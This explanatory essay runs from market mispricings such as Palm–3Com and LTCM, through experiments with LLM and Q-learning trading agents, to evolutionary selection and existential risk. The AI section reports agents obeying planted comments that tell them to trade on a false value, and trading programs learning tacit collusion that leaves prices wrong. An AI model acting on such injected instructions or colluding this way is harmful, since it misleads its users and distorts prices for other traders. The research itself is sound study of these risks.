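In March 2000, investors got the price of one company so wrong that anyone could check it by subtraction. 3Com, which made computer network equipment, owned Palm, a maker of hand-held computers. *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (Lamont and Thaler, 2003) describes the case. On March 2, 3Com sold about 5 percent of Palm to the public. It planned to give the rest to its own shareholders by the end of the year, at about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share.

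At the end of the first day, a Palm share cost $95.06. A 3Com share cost only $81.81, even though it came with a claim on about $145 worth of Palm, plus a profitable business and more than $10 in cash and securities. The rest of 3Com therefore had an implied value of minus $63 a share, or minus $22 billion. The *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* pointed this out the next day.

An arbitrageur could have bought one 3Com share, sold 1.525 Palm shares short, and pocketed $63. When 3Com handed out its Palm shares, the arbitrageur would have used them to return the borrowed ones and kept the 3Com share for nothing. But few Palm shares were available to borrow, because 3Com could not lend the 95 percent it still owned and small investors held many of the others. Lenders could therefore charge high fees. Prices of options, which are contracts to buy or sell a share later at a set price,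 implied that borrowing Palm from March to May cost about 119 percent a year.

The number of shares sold short grew slowly, from 19 percent of the publicly traded shares at the first count to 45 percent a month later and 148 percent in July. The figure could exceed 100 percent because a buyer can lend out a share that someone else has already borrowed and sold. The implied value of the rest of 3Com stayed negative for 47 trading days. It turned positive when the tax authorities approved the plan and 3Com announced a date for the handover.

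Cherkes, Jones and Spatt (2024), in *A Solution to the Palm–3Com Spinoff Puzzles*, argue that the prices were rational. The owner of a traded Palm share could collect fees for lending it, but the owner of a 3Com share could not collect fees on the Palm shares that 3Com held. If a $100 Palm share will earn $28 in fees before the handover, a Palm share held by 3Com is worth only $72. Uncertainty about the handover also helps explain 3Com's low price. They recalculate the value of the rest of 3Com on this basis and find that it was always positive.

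Their account explains why arbitrageurs couldn't make easy money. It explains less well why anyone paid $95 for a share and then didn't lend it. Somebody must always hold shares without lending them, because every borrowed share ends up with a buyer. Cherkes and colleagues suggest that the people who did so may have doubted that the handover would happen. But Lamont and Thaler point out that on March 17 anyone could have used options to get the equivalent of a Palm share in November for about $43, when the share itself cost $55. That trade didn't depend on 3Com's plans. The most likely explanation is that many buyers didn't know about it.

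Nobody needed to know more about Palm's business to see the error. The obstacle was in the arrangements for borrowing shares.

### Hard to beat, and still wrong

Lamont and Thaler separate two claims people often combine when they call markets efficient. The first is that investors can't easily earn unusual profits, and the second is that prices reflect fundamental value. If nobody could sell a share short, its price could be far too high without anyone being able to profit from the error. The market would be efficient in the first sense, but the company would still raise money too easily because its share price would mislead investors.

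There is strong evidence that markets are hard to beat. Over fifteen years, roughly nine in ten American funds that pick large-company shares do worse than the S&P 500, an index of 500 big companies. But this is weak evidence that prices are about right. Professional investors do much of the trading, so one fund's gain is largely another's loss, and after fees the average fund would trail the index even if prices were badly wrong. Few managers stay ahead for long, which does suggest that large errors are hard to find.

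Comparing parent companies with their subsidiaries is one of the few ways to measure how long a correction takes, since a parent should be worth at least as much as the shares it owns. Franzoni summarises a study of 82 cases between 1985 and 2000 in which the parent was worth less. Prices took an average of 236 days to come back into line, with a range of 1 to 2,796 days. In about 30 percent of cases prices never did, for example because another company bought one of the firms first.

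Anderson and Jansen (2022), in *Law of One Price Violation in Parent-Subsidiary Relations*, studied 130 parent-subsidiary pairs between 1996 and 2019 and found that 41 violated the law of one price at some point, for an average of 581 trading days. That average is almost certainly too high, because it includes 697 days for Palm, although 3Com gave away its remaining Palm shares less than five months after the sale. Their more useful finding is that violations occurred in every year of the period, so they were not peculiar to the technology boom.

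These errors are also the easiest to correct, because the two prices are simple to compare and often must meet on a set date. An ordinary share has no such date, and investors can disagree about its fundamental value indefinitely.

### Who stepped in at Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management, an American hedge fund, made large bets on price gaps that, unlike Palm's, had no date by which they had to close, or one that was years away. John Meriwether, a former bond trader, founded the fund in 1994, and its partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who shared the 1997 Nobel prize in economics. The fund looked for pairs of very similar assets with different prices, such as a newly issued US government bond and a slightly older, cheaper one. It bought the cheaper asset, sold the other short, and waited for the gap to close.

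Each gap was tiny, so the fund borrowed heavily to make the profits worthwhile. In 1998 it held about $125 billion of assets on less than $5 billion of its own capital. A 4 percent fall in the value of the assets would have wiped out that capital.

In August 1998 Russia devalued the rouble and defaulted on some of its debt. Frightened investors everywhere moved into the safest and most easily traded assets, which were often the ones the fund had sold short. The price gaps widened, and the fund lost about $1.8 billion that month. In early September Meriwether asked investors for more money and told them the opportunities were among the best the fund had ever had. He raised little, though he may well have been right about the opportunities.

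The fund's clients had mostly agreed not to withdraw at short notice, so the pressure came from the banks and brokers on the other side of its trades, who wanted more collateral as its losses grew. Shleifer and Vishny had warned the year before that creditors might force a sale sooner than clients would. If the banks and brokers had all seized and sold their collateral at once, prices would have moved even further from value, and other firms with similar positions would have lost money too.

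On September 20 officials from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the US Treasury went to the fund's offices in Connecticut to examine its positions. Each bank had known the size of its own dealings with the fund, but not the total. Three days later, after a meeting at the New York Fed, 14 banks and securities firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in exchange for 90 percent of the fund. The government provided no money.

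Many of the gaps then narrowed. The new owners sold the positions gradually, got their money back, and closed the fund in early 2000.

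## What happens when the traders are AI systems

AI systems already trade with real money. According to *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), 3,505 of them traded cryptocurrency with their users' funds for three weeks in February and March 2026. They all ran on the same large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In May, the American broker Robinhood announced that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts, as Galanis (2026) notes in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*.

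A market corrects its prices only if its traders respond to errors in the right way. Smith's students revised quotes that no one accepted, and arbitrageurs sell what they think is overpriced. Researchers have rerun several classic market experiments to see whether AI traders do the same.

### Smith's auction with language models

In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated Vernon Smith's 1962 double auction with AI agents in place of students. Eleven buyers had values from $0.75 to $3.25, and eleven sellers had costs over the same range, so the equilibrium was six trades at $2.00. The market opened for five rounds with the same values and costs. In each round, a computer picked an agent at random up to 300 times, and each time the chosen agent could make an offer. The researchers ran the market ten times with each of three models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4,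 the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Traders | Trades, round 5 | Average price, round 5 | Spread of prices around $2.00, rounds 1 and 5 | Efficiency, rounds 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's students | 6 | $2.03 | 11.8%, 3.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 27.6%, 11.7% | 79%, 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 24.7%, 28.1% | 83%, 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 20.1%, 15.6% | 47%, 67% |

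Only the smallest model followed the students' pattern, with prices gradually approaching $2.00. The GPT-5.4 agents usually beat the best offer by one cent and then waited for someone else to give way, so rounds ended before all the profitable trades were made. Gode and Sunder's random traders never had this problem, because they had no profit margin to protect.

Longer rounds might have let more of these trades go through, but a market that takes longer to reach equilibrium has misleading prices in the meantime. The researchers also caution that they did not design the experiment to compare large models with small ones, so the success of GPT-5.4 mini may not generalise.

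### Working out what other traders know

In Smith's auction, traders need to know only their own value or cost, but the value of a share depends on facts scattered among many people. For its price to be right, traders have to infer what others know from their trades. Galanis tested whether AI agents can do this.

Three agents traded a security that paid 1 if the answer to a question was Yes and nothing if it was No. The question might be whether a company's profits would exceed 1 million. The answer depended on three signals, such as whether sales in a certain country would pass 1 million, and each signal was equally likely to be Yes or No. The agents knew the rule linking the signals to the answer, but none could see all three signals. They took turns trading with an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and raises the price as traders buy. Under its pricing formula,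 an agent maximizes its expected profit on the current trade by moving the price to its own estimate of the chance of Yes.

Galanis set four levels of difficulty. At the easiest, each agent saw one of three signals, and the security paid if at least two were Yes. All three were Yes. The first agent should see a 75 percent chance that at least one of the other two signals is Yes, and move the price to 0.75. If it had seen a No, it would have moved the price to 0.25, so the second agent can infer that the first signal is Yes. The second agent also saw a Yes, so it should move the price to 1.

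At the medium and hard levels, the security paid only if all three signals were Yes. The medium level was easier because the third agent's signal was No, which by itself determined the answer.

The hardest level is a version of a well-known logic puzzle. The security paid only if exactly two signals were Yes, and each agent saw the other two agents' signals but not its own. All three were Yes again, so the security was worth nothing. Perfect reasoners would find this out as follows:

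1. Agent 1 sees two Yeses. Its own signal could be either, so it moves the price to 0.5. If it had seen two Nos, it would have moved the price to 0. Everyone now knows that signals 2 and 3 are not both No.
2. Agent 2 sees that signals 1 and 3 are Yes and leaves the price at 0.5. If signal 3 had been No, agent 2 would have known that its own signal was Yes. It would then have known the answer and moved the price to 0 or 1.
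3. Agent 3 notices that the price did not move, and infers that its own signal is Yes. That makes three, so it moves the price to 0.

A theorem by the economist Michael Ostrovsky implies that rational traders should bring the price to the truth at all four levels of difficulty. In January 2026 Galanis ran 1,772 markets with eight models: Claude Haiku 3.5 and 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini, and two small models, gemma3:4b and qwen3:8b. The median probability assigned to the correct answer was almost 1 at the two easier levels, 0.73 at the hard level and 0.5 at the hardest, no better than a coin toss. Letting the agents post comments, letting them trade for more rounds, and telling a second group of agents what had and had not worked in the earlier markets all made no detectable difference.

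In April, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows the share of markets that ended within 0.1 of the truth.

| Level | Four most capable teams, January | Newer models, April |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | 22.2% | 16.7% |

At the hardest level, the newer models made fewer bad mistakes but did not find the answer more often. Across all the January teams, 30 percent of these markets ended close to the wrong answer, compared with 10 percent in April. The share that ended near 0.5 rose from 38 to 66 percent, and a price of 0.5 gives no information about the answer.

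People may do no better. Galanis cites an experiment by the economist Terri Kneeland, who estimated that 93 percent of people act rationally, but that only 44 percent reason to a third level, where they rely on what others think about what others think, and 22 percent to a fourth. Her subjects played different games, so the comparison is indirect. Galanis also cites an analysis of 664 experimental markets with human traders, in which prices reflected less than half of the traders' private information. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since April, and these may do better.

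### Fewer bubbles, until the models mix

AI traders have generally kept prices closer to fundamental value than people have in experimental markets. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, had people and language models trade a share for 30 periods while its fundamental value stayed at 14. In the 19 markets with people, the average price was typically off by about 21, more than the share was worth. With 20 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet the typical error was 0.7, and with GPT-4o it was 0.9. Grok-2 and GPT-3.5 inflated the price, but their errors were at most about a quarter of the human figure. When six models traded in the same market, the price stayed near 14 in two of three runs and formed a bubble in the other.

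*Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) cites two more studies from 2025 with similar results. In one, older models were less prone to bubbles than people, and in the other, newer reasoning models priced assets at fundamental value. Saxena and colleagues then tested 15 models in a market that is harder to keep stable, which the economist Cars Hommes and colleagues designed for people in 2008.

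In this market six participants forecast the next period's price, for 50 periods. The asset pays an average dividend of 3, and cash earns 5 percent interest. A computer sets the current price *p* from the average forecast *f*:

*p* = (*f* + 3) / 1.05

If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 63 / 1.05 = 60, which is the fundamental value. If the forecasts average 400, the price is 384, so high forecasts produce a price close to what was forecast. Participants earn more the closer their own forecast is to the actual price, and nothing if they miss by more than 7. They don't know the equation, but they know the dividend and the interest rate and could work out the fundamental value from them. Even so, five of the six human groups produced bubbles.

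Saxena and colleagues first filled each market with six copies of one model. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods.

| Behaviour | Models |
|---|---|
| Price at or very near 60 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini |
| No bubble, but biased forecasts | GPT-4.1, GPT-4o Mini, Gemma 3, OLMO-Instruct, Qwen2.5, two small versions of DeepSeek's R1 |
| Bubbles in every run | o3, o3-mini, OLMO-Think, Qwen3-14B |
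| Bubbles in 40 percent of runs | Qwen3-32B |

The bubbles came mostly from moderately capable models, which could project an accelerating trend but did not settle on the fundamental value. When the researchers switched off Qwen3-14B's step-by-step reasoning, its bubbles disappeared.

Six different models then traded together in one market, which was run 50 times. Only two of the six, Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think, produced bubbles on their own, but 52 percent of the mixed markets had one. In 12 percent of runs, the first half was fairly calm and a bubble formed in the second. The price sometimes rose much above 650, which could not have happened if Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, which were also in this market, had kept forecasting 60.

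To see why these two models changed course, the researchers put each one in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both started with a forecast of 60 and gave it up, because a forecast of 60 earns nothing when the price is 300. Gemini 3 Flash then based its forecast on what it expected the others to forecast, which pushes the price further from its value. If the other five agents forecast 400, the price is 330 when the sixth forecasts 60 and 384 when it also forecasts 400.

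Gemini 3 Flash earned an average of 536 points a period, and the Qwen agents in its markets earned 388. Bubbles in those markets took 6.1 periods to peak, and prices then fell by half in 5.9, compared with 6.6 and 8.6 periods in markets with six Qwen agents. GPT-5 Mini moved towards the trend more cautiously. Its markets took 9.2 periods to peak, but it earned only 320 points, less than the Qwen agents around it. Its caution calmed the market but reduced its own earnings, much as refusing to buy technology shares in 1999 reduced the Tiger fund's.

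Some of Gemini 3 Flash's advantage may have come from its training. It recognised the experiment and sometimes referred to the price equation, which the researchers had not given it. The experimental market also lacks the usual means of correction, because participants are paid to predict the price and cannot bet against it. The traders in the 2025 experiments by Henning and colleagues could sell an overpriced share. Real markets reward both predicting the price and betting against it, so an advanced model might add to a bubble or help to end it, depending on which pays better at the time.

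### When every trader makes the same mistake

AI agents can be very good at correcting a price when they know what the asset is worth. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, simulated a market for an asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders placed random orders. The others were copies of one language model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash) that could see an estimate of the true value. The larger the language models' share of the market, the more closely the price followed the true value.

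Then the researchers showed every agent eight comments a round, all claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30 percent too high and telling the agent to trade on a lower figure. In a market of only AI agents, the price strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as when all trading was random. When the value rose to 120, agents concluded the asset was overpriced and sold it. Only 42 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders moved the price in the right direction.

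This was a severe test because the comments contained an instruction and the agents had no independent way to check them. People might have followed the comments too, and the simulation had no human traders for comparison. But a group of people would probably have disagreed about them, and some would have traded against the others.

Using models from several companies may not bring back that disagreement. Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading situations and removed the part of each model's orders that responded to mispricing. The remaining behaviour was more alike in pairs of models that scored higher on general ability, and whether the same company had built both made no significant difference. Averaging over any number of these models would have removed only about half of the variance in this behaviour. The study had only 21 pairs to compare, so the exact strength of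 the link between ability and similarity is uncertain.

### How programs learn to hold back

Traders who know what an asset is worth can also leave its price wrong by trading too little. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which a few speculators know the asset's value. Their orders push the price towards that value, which reduces the profit left for all of them. If they all trade cautiously instead of competing through heavy trading, the price stays further from the value and they earn more between them. People usually have to communicate to achieve such restraint, and an agreement to restrain trade can break competition law.

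The speculators in the simulation were programs that used Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning. Each program estimated what each action would earn in each situation. It usually took the action with the highest estimate, occasionally tried another, and updated its estimates after each result. The programs could not communicate and had not been told to cooperate, but they learned to trade cautiously and earned more than speculators who competed with one another would have.

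Where there was little random trading and prices were otherwise not very efficient, the programs learned what economists call a price-trigger strategy. They limited their trading as long as the price stayed near the level that limited trading produces. When it moved far from that level, which can mean that one of them has traded heavily, they all traded heavily and everyone's profits fell. A program that traded heavily while the others held back therefore lost more than it gained.

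Price triggers do not work when there is a lot of random trading. In those conditions, the programs became cautious because of a flaw in how they learned. Suppose heavy trading earns 20 or loses 4 with equal probability, an average gain of 8, and cautious trading always earns 5. A program that gives most weight to its latest results will switch to cautious trading after losing 4. It then keeps earning 5 and, unless it tries heavy trading again, never corrects its low estimate of what heavy trading earns. A gain of 20 has no such lasting effect, because the program keeps trading heavily until it makes a loss. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

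Either way, prices contained less information and were further from value. The error remained even though every program received accurate reports of its own profits and acted on them.

Dou and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept. The programs all used the same algorithm with the same settings, and a better program could presumably have taken the others' profits. They think firms are unlikely to deploy one, because rivals would then upgrade too, until hardly anyone made a profit. But this assumes each firm would give up an immediate advantage to protect a shared one, which competing firms often fail to do.

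Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it implies a secret agreement, though the Wharton researchers say there was none. The distinction matters a great deal to a court, but the price is equally wrong whatever the behaviour is called. Language models raise a different difficulty. Investigators often treat prices above the competitive level as a sign of collusion, but Struski and colleagues found that language models may not reach the competitive price in the first place.

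### Traders that people cannot interpret

Researchers can inspect a Q-learning program and see why it trades cautiously. Brunnermeier is concerned with traders that people cannot inspect this way. He presented his paper in August 2026 at the Jackson Hole symposium, an annual meeting of central bankers and economists. Its main idea is "asymmetric understanding", which he contrasts with the familiar problem of asymmetric information.

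The seller of a used car may know that the brakes are worn when the buyer does not. This is asymmetric information, and the seller can end it by telling the buyer, because both know what worn brakes are. Asymmetric understanding remains even if the better-informed side discloses everything. An AI agent may act on patterns that match no human concept, so a person trading with it could see every number inside it and still not know what it will do next. The agent, meanwhile, may have learned from human writing how people think.

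Brunnermeier argues that this could make prices harder to interpret. When the cannery's managers are deciding whether to switch to aluminium cans, they can guess how long a rise in the price of tin will last if they know the usual reasons people buy tin. If most of the buying comes from agents whose reasons nobody can reconstruct, the managers have less idea what the price means for their plans.

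Brunnermeier's slides quote the historian Yuval Noah Harari's prediction that within ten years nobody will understand the financial system. By Hayek's account, nobody understands the whole system now, and markets work anyway. Losing the ability to interpret prices would be a greater change, because people would then understand neither the whole system nor its signals.

None of the experiments with AI traders shows this happening. In Galanis's hardest markets, the agents failed to understand one another, and the experimenter could see where they went wrong. Saxena and colleagues could read the agents' stated reasons for their forecasts. But such explanations may not match what drives a model's decisions, as Struski and colleagues warn about the reasoning text they analysed.

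According to Saphir's report from the symposium, Brunnermeier thinks AI may soon predict what central bankers will do before they know it themselves, and trade on that. He recommends simpler and blunter rules, which leave less to exploit. He argues that deliberate vagueness would no longer keep traders guessing, and that only decisions with a genuinely random element would. He also thinks circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically, are partly an illusion.

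Gilliam, in *AI could make markets unintelligible*, proposes dividing markets into segments and keeping one for people, as a fallback if the segments with AI agents fail. He compares this to cash, which is inconvenient but still works if a cyberattack shuts down electronic payments. But if traders can buy in one segment and sell in the other, arbitrage will bring the AI agents' prices into the human segment. If they can't, the same asset may have two prices, and the price in the human segment won't reflect whatever the AI agents have correctly worked out.

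Brunnermeier calls his policy ideas speculative and says that he is describing an extreme case so that people can prepare for it. He expects AI to make financial advice cheaper, catch more fraud and help supervisors respond faster in a crisis. He writes that these advantages "likely outweigh the downside risks".

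## Selection needs failures that are repeated and survivable

A market can improve even if the traders who misjudge prices never learn from their mistakes. Heavy losses can force them to stop trading, which leaves more of the trading to people who judged better. This process, called selection, corrects errors without anyone having to know what the error was or how to fix it. But it works through failures, which the rest of the market has to survive.

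### What selection requires

Biologists usually name three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ from one another (variation), offspring must tend to resemble their parents (inheritance), and some variants must leave more surviving offspring than others (differential survival). In 1970 George Price, an American scientist working in London, published an equation that covers all three:

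w̄ Δz̄ = cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is how much of some trait an individual has, w is the number of surviving offspring it leaves, and a bar marks an average over the population. The left side is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next, multiplied by the average number of offspring. The covariance, cov(w, z), is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. Δz is the difference in the trait between an individual's offspring and the individual, and E(w Δz) is the average of w times Δz over the parents.

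Suppose that birds hunt a population of 300 beetles, and that a thicker shell makes a beetle harder to eat.

| Shell thickness | Beetles | Surviving offspring per beetle | Total offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 2 mm | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 3 mm | 100 | 1.5 | 150 |

The average shell is 2 mm thick and the average beetle leaves one offspring. The covariance is the average of w times z (2.33) minus the product of the two averages (2), which is 0.33. If offspring inherit their parents' shell thickness exactly, the last term of the equation is zero, and the next generation's shells average 2.33 mm.

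If offspring are only half as far from 2 mm as their parents, the last term is −0.17 and the average rises by only 0.17 mm. If shell thickness doesn't pass to offspring at all, the last term is −0.33 and the next generation averages 2 mm again, even though the birds have eaten just as many thin-shelled beetles. If all the beetles had equally thick shells, or all left the same number of offspring, the covariance would be zero and there would be no selection.

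### Firms that survive without knowing why

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian applied this reasoning to firms. Economists had assumed that firms maximise profit, but Alchian pointed out that a firm facing an uncertain future can't know which action will be most profitable. He thought economics could do without the assumption, because loss-making firms disappear and leave the profitable ones, whatever their owners were thinking.

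Alchian imagined thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where people will still be driving the next day, although none of the drivers knew where the petrol was. If someone moves the petrol to another road, the traffic will move there too, even though no driver has changed roads.

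He also gave a more practical example. Suppose wages rise, and every employer tells a researcher that this has not changed how many people they employ. Firms that already used more machinery and fewer workers now have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive. The average firm ends up with fewer workers for each machine, even though no firm changed its own mix of the two.

Alchian believed that real firms copy what seems to work for others rather than acting at random. Sometimes they copy it badly and hit on something better. He compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and profit to natural selection.

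He also warned against reading too much into a firm's long life. In an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, and each pair plays until the two players are level again. After ten years of eight-hour days, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. If their heirs carried on, a dozen or so pairs would still be playing after a thousand years. A firm that has lasted a century may therefore have been lucky, and nobody can tell without knowing how many firms started.

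Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that economists can treat firms as if they maximised their returns, because firms that happen to act this way will prosper and the others will run out of money. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017), the introduction to a journal's special issue, calls Alchian's version much milder. Alchian claimed only that the survivors are better than their actual competitors, so a firm could survive without maximising its returns if its competitors did worse.

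### What firms inherit

Sidney Winter tested Friedman's claim in work he began as a doctoral student in 1959. His main objection, as Tokumaru explains in *Innovation and Organization*, was that selection needs some link between what a firm does one year and what it does the next. If firms acted at random, the market could remove this year's worst performers and the survivors would be no better next year, like the beetles whose shells did not pass to their offspring. Alchian's travellers seem to escape this problem only because they choose a road once and then stay on it.

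Winter answered that firms carry forward rules, such as how to set prices or when to invest. He and Richard Nelson called these routines in a 1982 book. But the market rewards actions, and different rules can produce the same action. Suppose two bakeries each spend $2.50 to make a loaf and sell it for $3.00. One owner has worked out that $3.00 is the most profitable price. The other always adds 20 percent to the cost. They earn the same, so selection can't favor one rule over the other.

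If flour then becomes more expensive and a loaf costs $3.00 to make, the second owner will charge $3.60. The most profitable price may now be $3.30, in which case the second owner earns less than the first. But flour may become cheap again before the second bakery runs out of money. Winter concluded that selection would remove the worse rule only if conditions changed enough to expose it and stayed that way long enough, and he was unsure that both would happen.

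Growth can also change which firms are profitable, as *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* illustrates with a model of a whole economy. If conditions stayed constant, profitable firms would grow and unprofitable ones would shrink. But growing firms buy more materials and sell more goods, which changes prices, so a method that was profitable when few firms used it may stop being profitable when many do.

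Looking back in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, Winter (2016) wrote that Friedman's conclusion depended on several key assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. In *Optimisation and Evolution*, Hodgson (1994) observed that economists still often quoted Friedman's article, while Winter's earlier criticism was less well known.

### How fast selection works

Suppose a firm with a better method has 1 percent of a market and grows 3 percent a year faster than its rivals. The ratio of its sales to theirs starts at 1 to 99 and rises by 3 percent a year, so the firm needs ln(99)/ln(1.03), or about 155 years, to win half the market. If it grows 10 percent a year faster, it still needs about 48 years. Imitation is much quicker, but it requires people to notice the firm's success and make a reasonable guess at its cause.

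Simulations in *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* also suggest that competition can take a very long time to settle and that weaker strategies often survive if they gain a foothold early. In a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, a firm's results depend partly on skill and partly on luck. If luck tends to persist and is occasionally extreme, the best results over many years come mostly from luck, and selection can work against the most skilful firms. A firm can also be good enough at one thing to survive despite being bad at another, and imitators may copy both the strength and the weakness.

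Efficiency can also be a weakness. Tokumaru describes a 1986 simulation by Ulrich Witt in which firms that maximised profit earned the most but survived less well than firms that followed simple rules. The maximisers had almost exactly the capacity they needed, which left them little margin when demand changed unexpectedly.

These results undermine Friedman's claim more than they undermine the counterargument, which needs only some correction to happen without anyone understanding the whole. A bakery that sells every loaf below cost will close unless somebody keeps putting money into it. Such closures remove large errors even if nobody in the trade understands the economy, though small errors may last for decades.

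### A population of one

A firm can try something, see what happens, and try something else. Alchian doubted that this would lead it to the best course of action. He compared the firm to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. The grasshopper can climb to the top of one rock, but it might have to go down before it could reach the top of the mound. If conditions keep changing, the firm also can't compare one attempt with the next. For a single firm, Alchian wrote, "Trial and error becomes survival or death". Methods that work can still emerge in the economy as a whole, because many firms are trying different things at once.

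Selection depends on there being many units, most of which survive when one fails. When a bakery closes, its customers buy bread elsewhere and another baker may buy the oven. Even firms do not always meet this condition. The banks that rescued Long-Term Capital Management did so partly because its collapse would have hurt them too.

If each trial of something new carries an independent 1 percent chance of ruining whoever tries it, the probability of surviving n trials is 0.99ⁿ.

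| Trials | Firms expected to survive out of 1,000 | Chance that a single civilisation survives |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 904 | 90% |
| 100 | 366 | 37% |
| 500 | 7 | 0.7% |

The percentages are the same in both columns, but the consequences are different. After 100 trials the economy has lost about 634 firms, and new firms can take their places and copy the 366 that survived. The civilisation has a 37 percent chance of being there at all. If it is ruined, nobody is left to copy anything. (If the thousand firms all made the same mistake at the same time, they would be in much the same position as the civilisation.)

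The Price equation leads to the same conclusion. In a population of one there is no variation, so the covariance is zero and selection contributes nothing. A single civilisation can improve only through the equation's other term, by changing itself. Biologists who suspect that living things regulate the whole planet face the same difficulty, because there is only one Earth.

If the civilisation learned enough from each trial to change itself and cut the risk of the next one by a tenth, its chance of surviving all 100 would be about 90 percent instead of 37. But it would have to learn from events other than its own ruin.

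A civilisation learns very little about its risk of ruin from a clean record. Its chance of getting through 50 trials unharmed is 61 percent if the risk is 1 percent per trial, and 95 percent if the risk is 0.1 percent. So 50 safe trials are only slight evidence that the risk is the lower one. Besides, anyone who looks back at their civilisation's history will find that it has not yet been ruined, whatever the risk was.

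The claim that an economy run by AI could correct itself as markets and evolution do depends on whether its parts can fail separately. If thousands of AI systems run thousands of firms, and one firm can collapse without bringing down the others, selection can correct errors in individual firms, but not an error that brings down the whole economy.

### When selection destroys a population

Selection can also ruin the population it acts on. Biologists call this evolutionary suicide, which *Evolutionary suicide* (2005) defines as adaptation that leaves a previously viable population unable to survive. It can happen because selection favours individuals that leave more offspring now, and a trait that helps an individual outcompete its neighbours may harm the whole population once it is common.

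When cells of the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* run out of food, they gather into mounds, where some become hardy spores and many of the others die. Some mutants, known as cheaters, produce few spores by themselves but more than their share when mixed with normal cells.

In an example with invented numbers, a colony of 1,000 cells starves repeatedly. Each time, it forms one spore for every five normal cells, meaning those that are not cheaters. Each spore then grows into ten cells, up to a limit of 1,000 for the colony. The ratio of cheaters to normal cells starts at 1 to 99 and doubles with every famine.

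| Famines so far | Cheaters' share of the colony | Cells in the colony |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 7 | 56% | 1,000 |
| 8 | 72% | 872 |
| 9 | 84% | 486 |
| 10 | 91% | 158 |
| 11 | 95% | 28 |
| 12 | 98% | 3 |

The colony dies out at the next famine. Cheaters did better than normal cells in every famine, so selection favoured them until the end. The colony's size showed no sign of the problem through the first seven famines, and by then more than half of the cells were cheaters.

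In 2003 Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer mixed cheaters with normal cells and put them through several cycles of starvation and growth. Some cheaters became common without doing much damage, others died out while the normal cells survived, and in some mixtures the whole population went extinct.

*Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* notes that evolutionary suicide occurs in many kinds of ecological model but that empirical researchers have given it little attention. In one common type of model, a population evolves past the point where it can sustain itself and suddenly collapses. The paper's example is a predator that evolves to eat something different.

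Selection among individuals may also make extinction more likely without causing it directly. *Approaches to Macroevolution* lists large body size in mammals, self-fertilisation in plants and asexual reproduction in animals as possible examples. A plant that fertilises itself can produce seed with no other plant nearby, but its descendants may have too little genetic variety to cope with a new disease.

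Most species that have ever lived are extinct, and a common estimate is more than 99 percent. The usual explanation is environmental change, but nobody knows how often evolutionary suicide was the cause, since fossils rarely show why a species disappeared. Life has continued after every extinction so far because other species remained.

### Wildavsky and Bostrom on learning from failure

People who survive a failure can learn from it without waiting for selection. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a well-known case for relying on this kind of learning in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He objected to the rule that nobody should try a new technology until its makers have shown that it will do no harm. Such a rule would prevent some injuries, but it would also keep out inventions that would have prevented more, and nobody would notice the loss because the inventions would never exist.

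Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, which means predicting and preventing particular dangers, from resilience, which is the ability to cope with dangers after they appear. Predictions are often wrong, so a society that relies on anticipation spends much of its money on dangers that never arrive. Wealth and general knowledge help against almost any danger, including ones nobody predicted. Wildavsky accepted that anticipation makes sense when people can predict a danger with confidence, but he thought they seldom can. He saw trial and error as a way of accepting small dangers to reduce large ones.

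The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in a 2002 paper, *Existential Risks*, that trial and error does not work for existential risks. He defined these as risks that threaten to wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or to curtail its potential permanently and drastically. Humanity has learned to handle fires, epidemics and poisonous foods because they have happened many times, and even the worst left survivors who could learn from them. People could not learn from an existential disaster in this way. Bostrom concluded that they would have to foresee such dangers and pay to prevent them without having experienced them.

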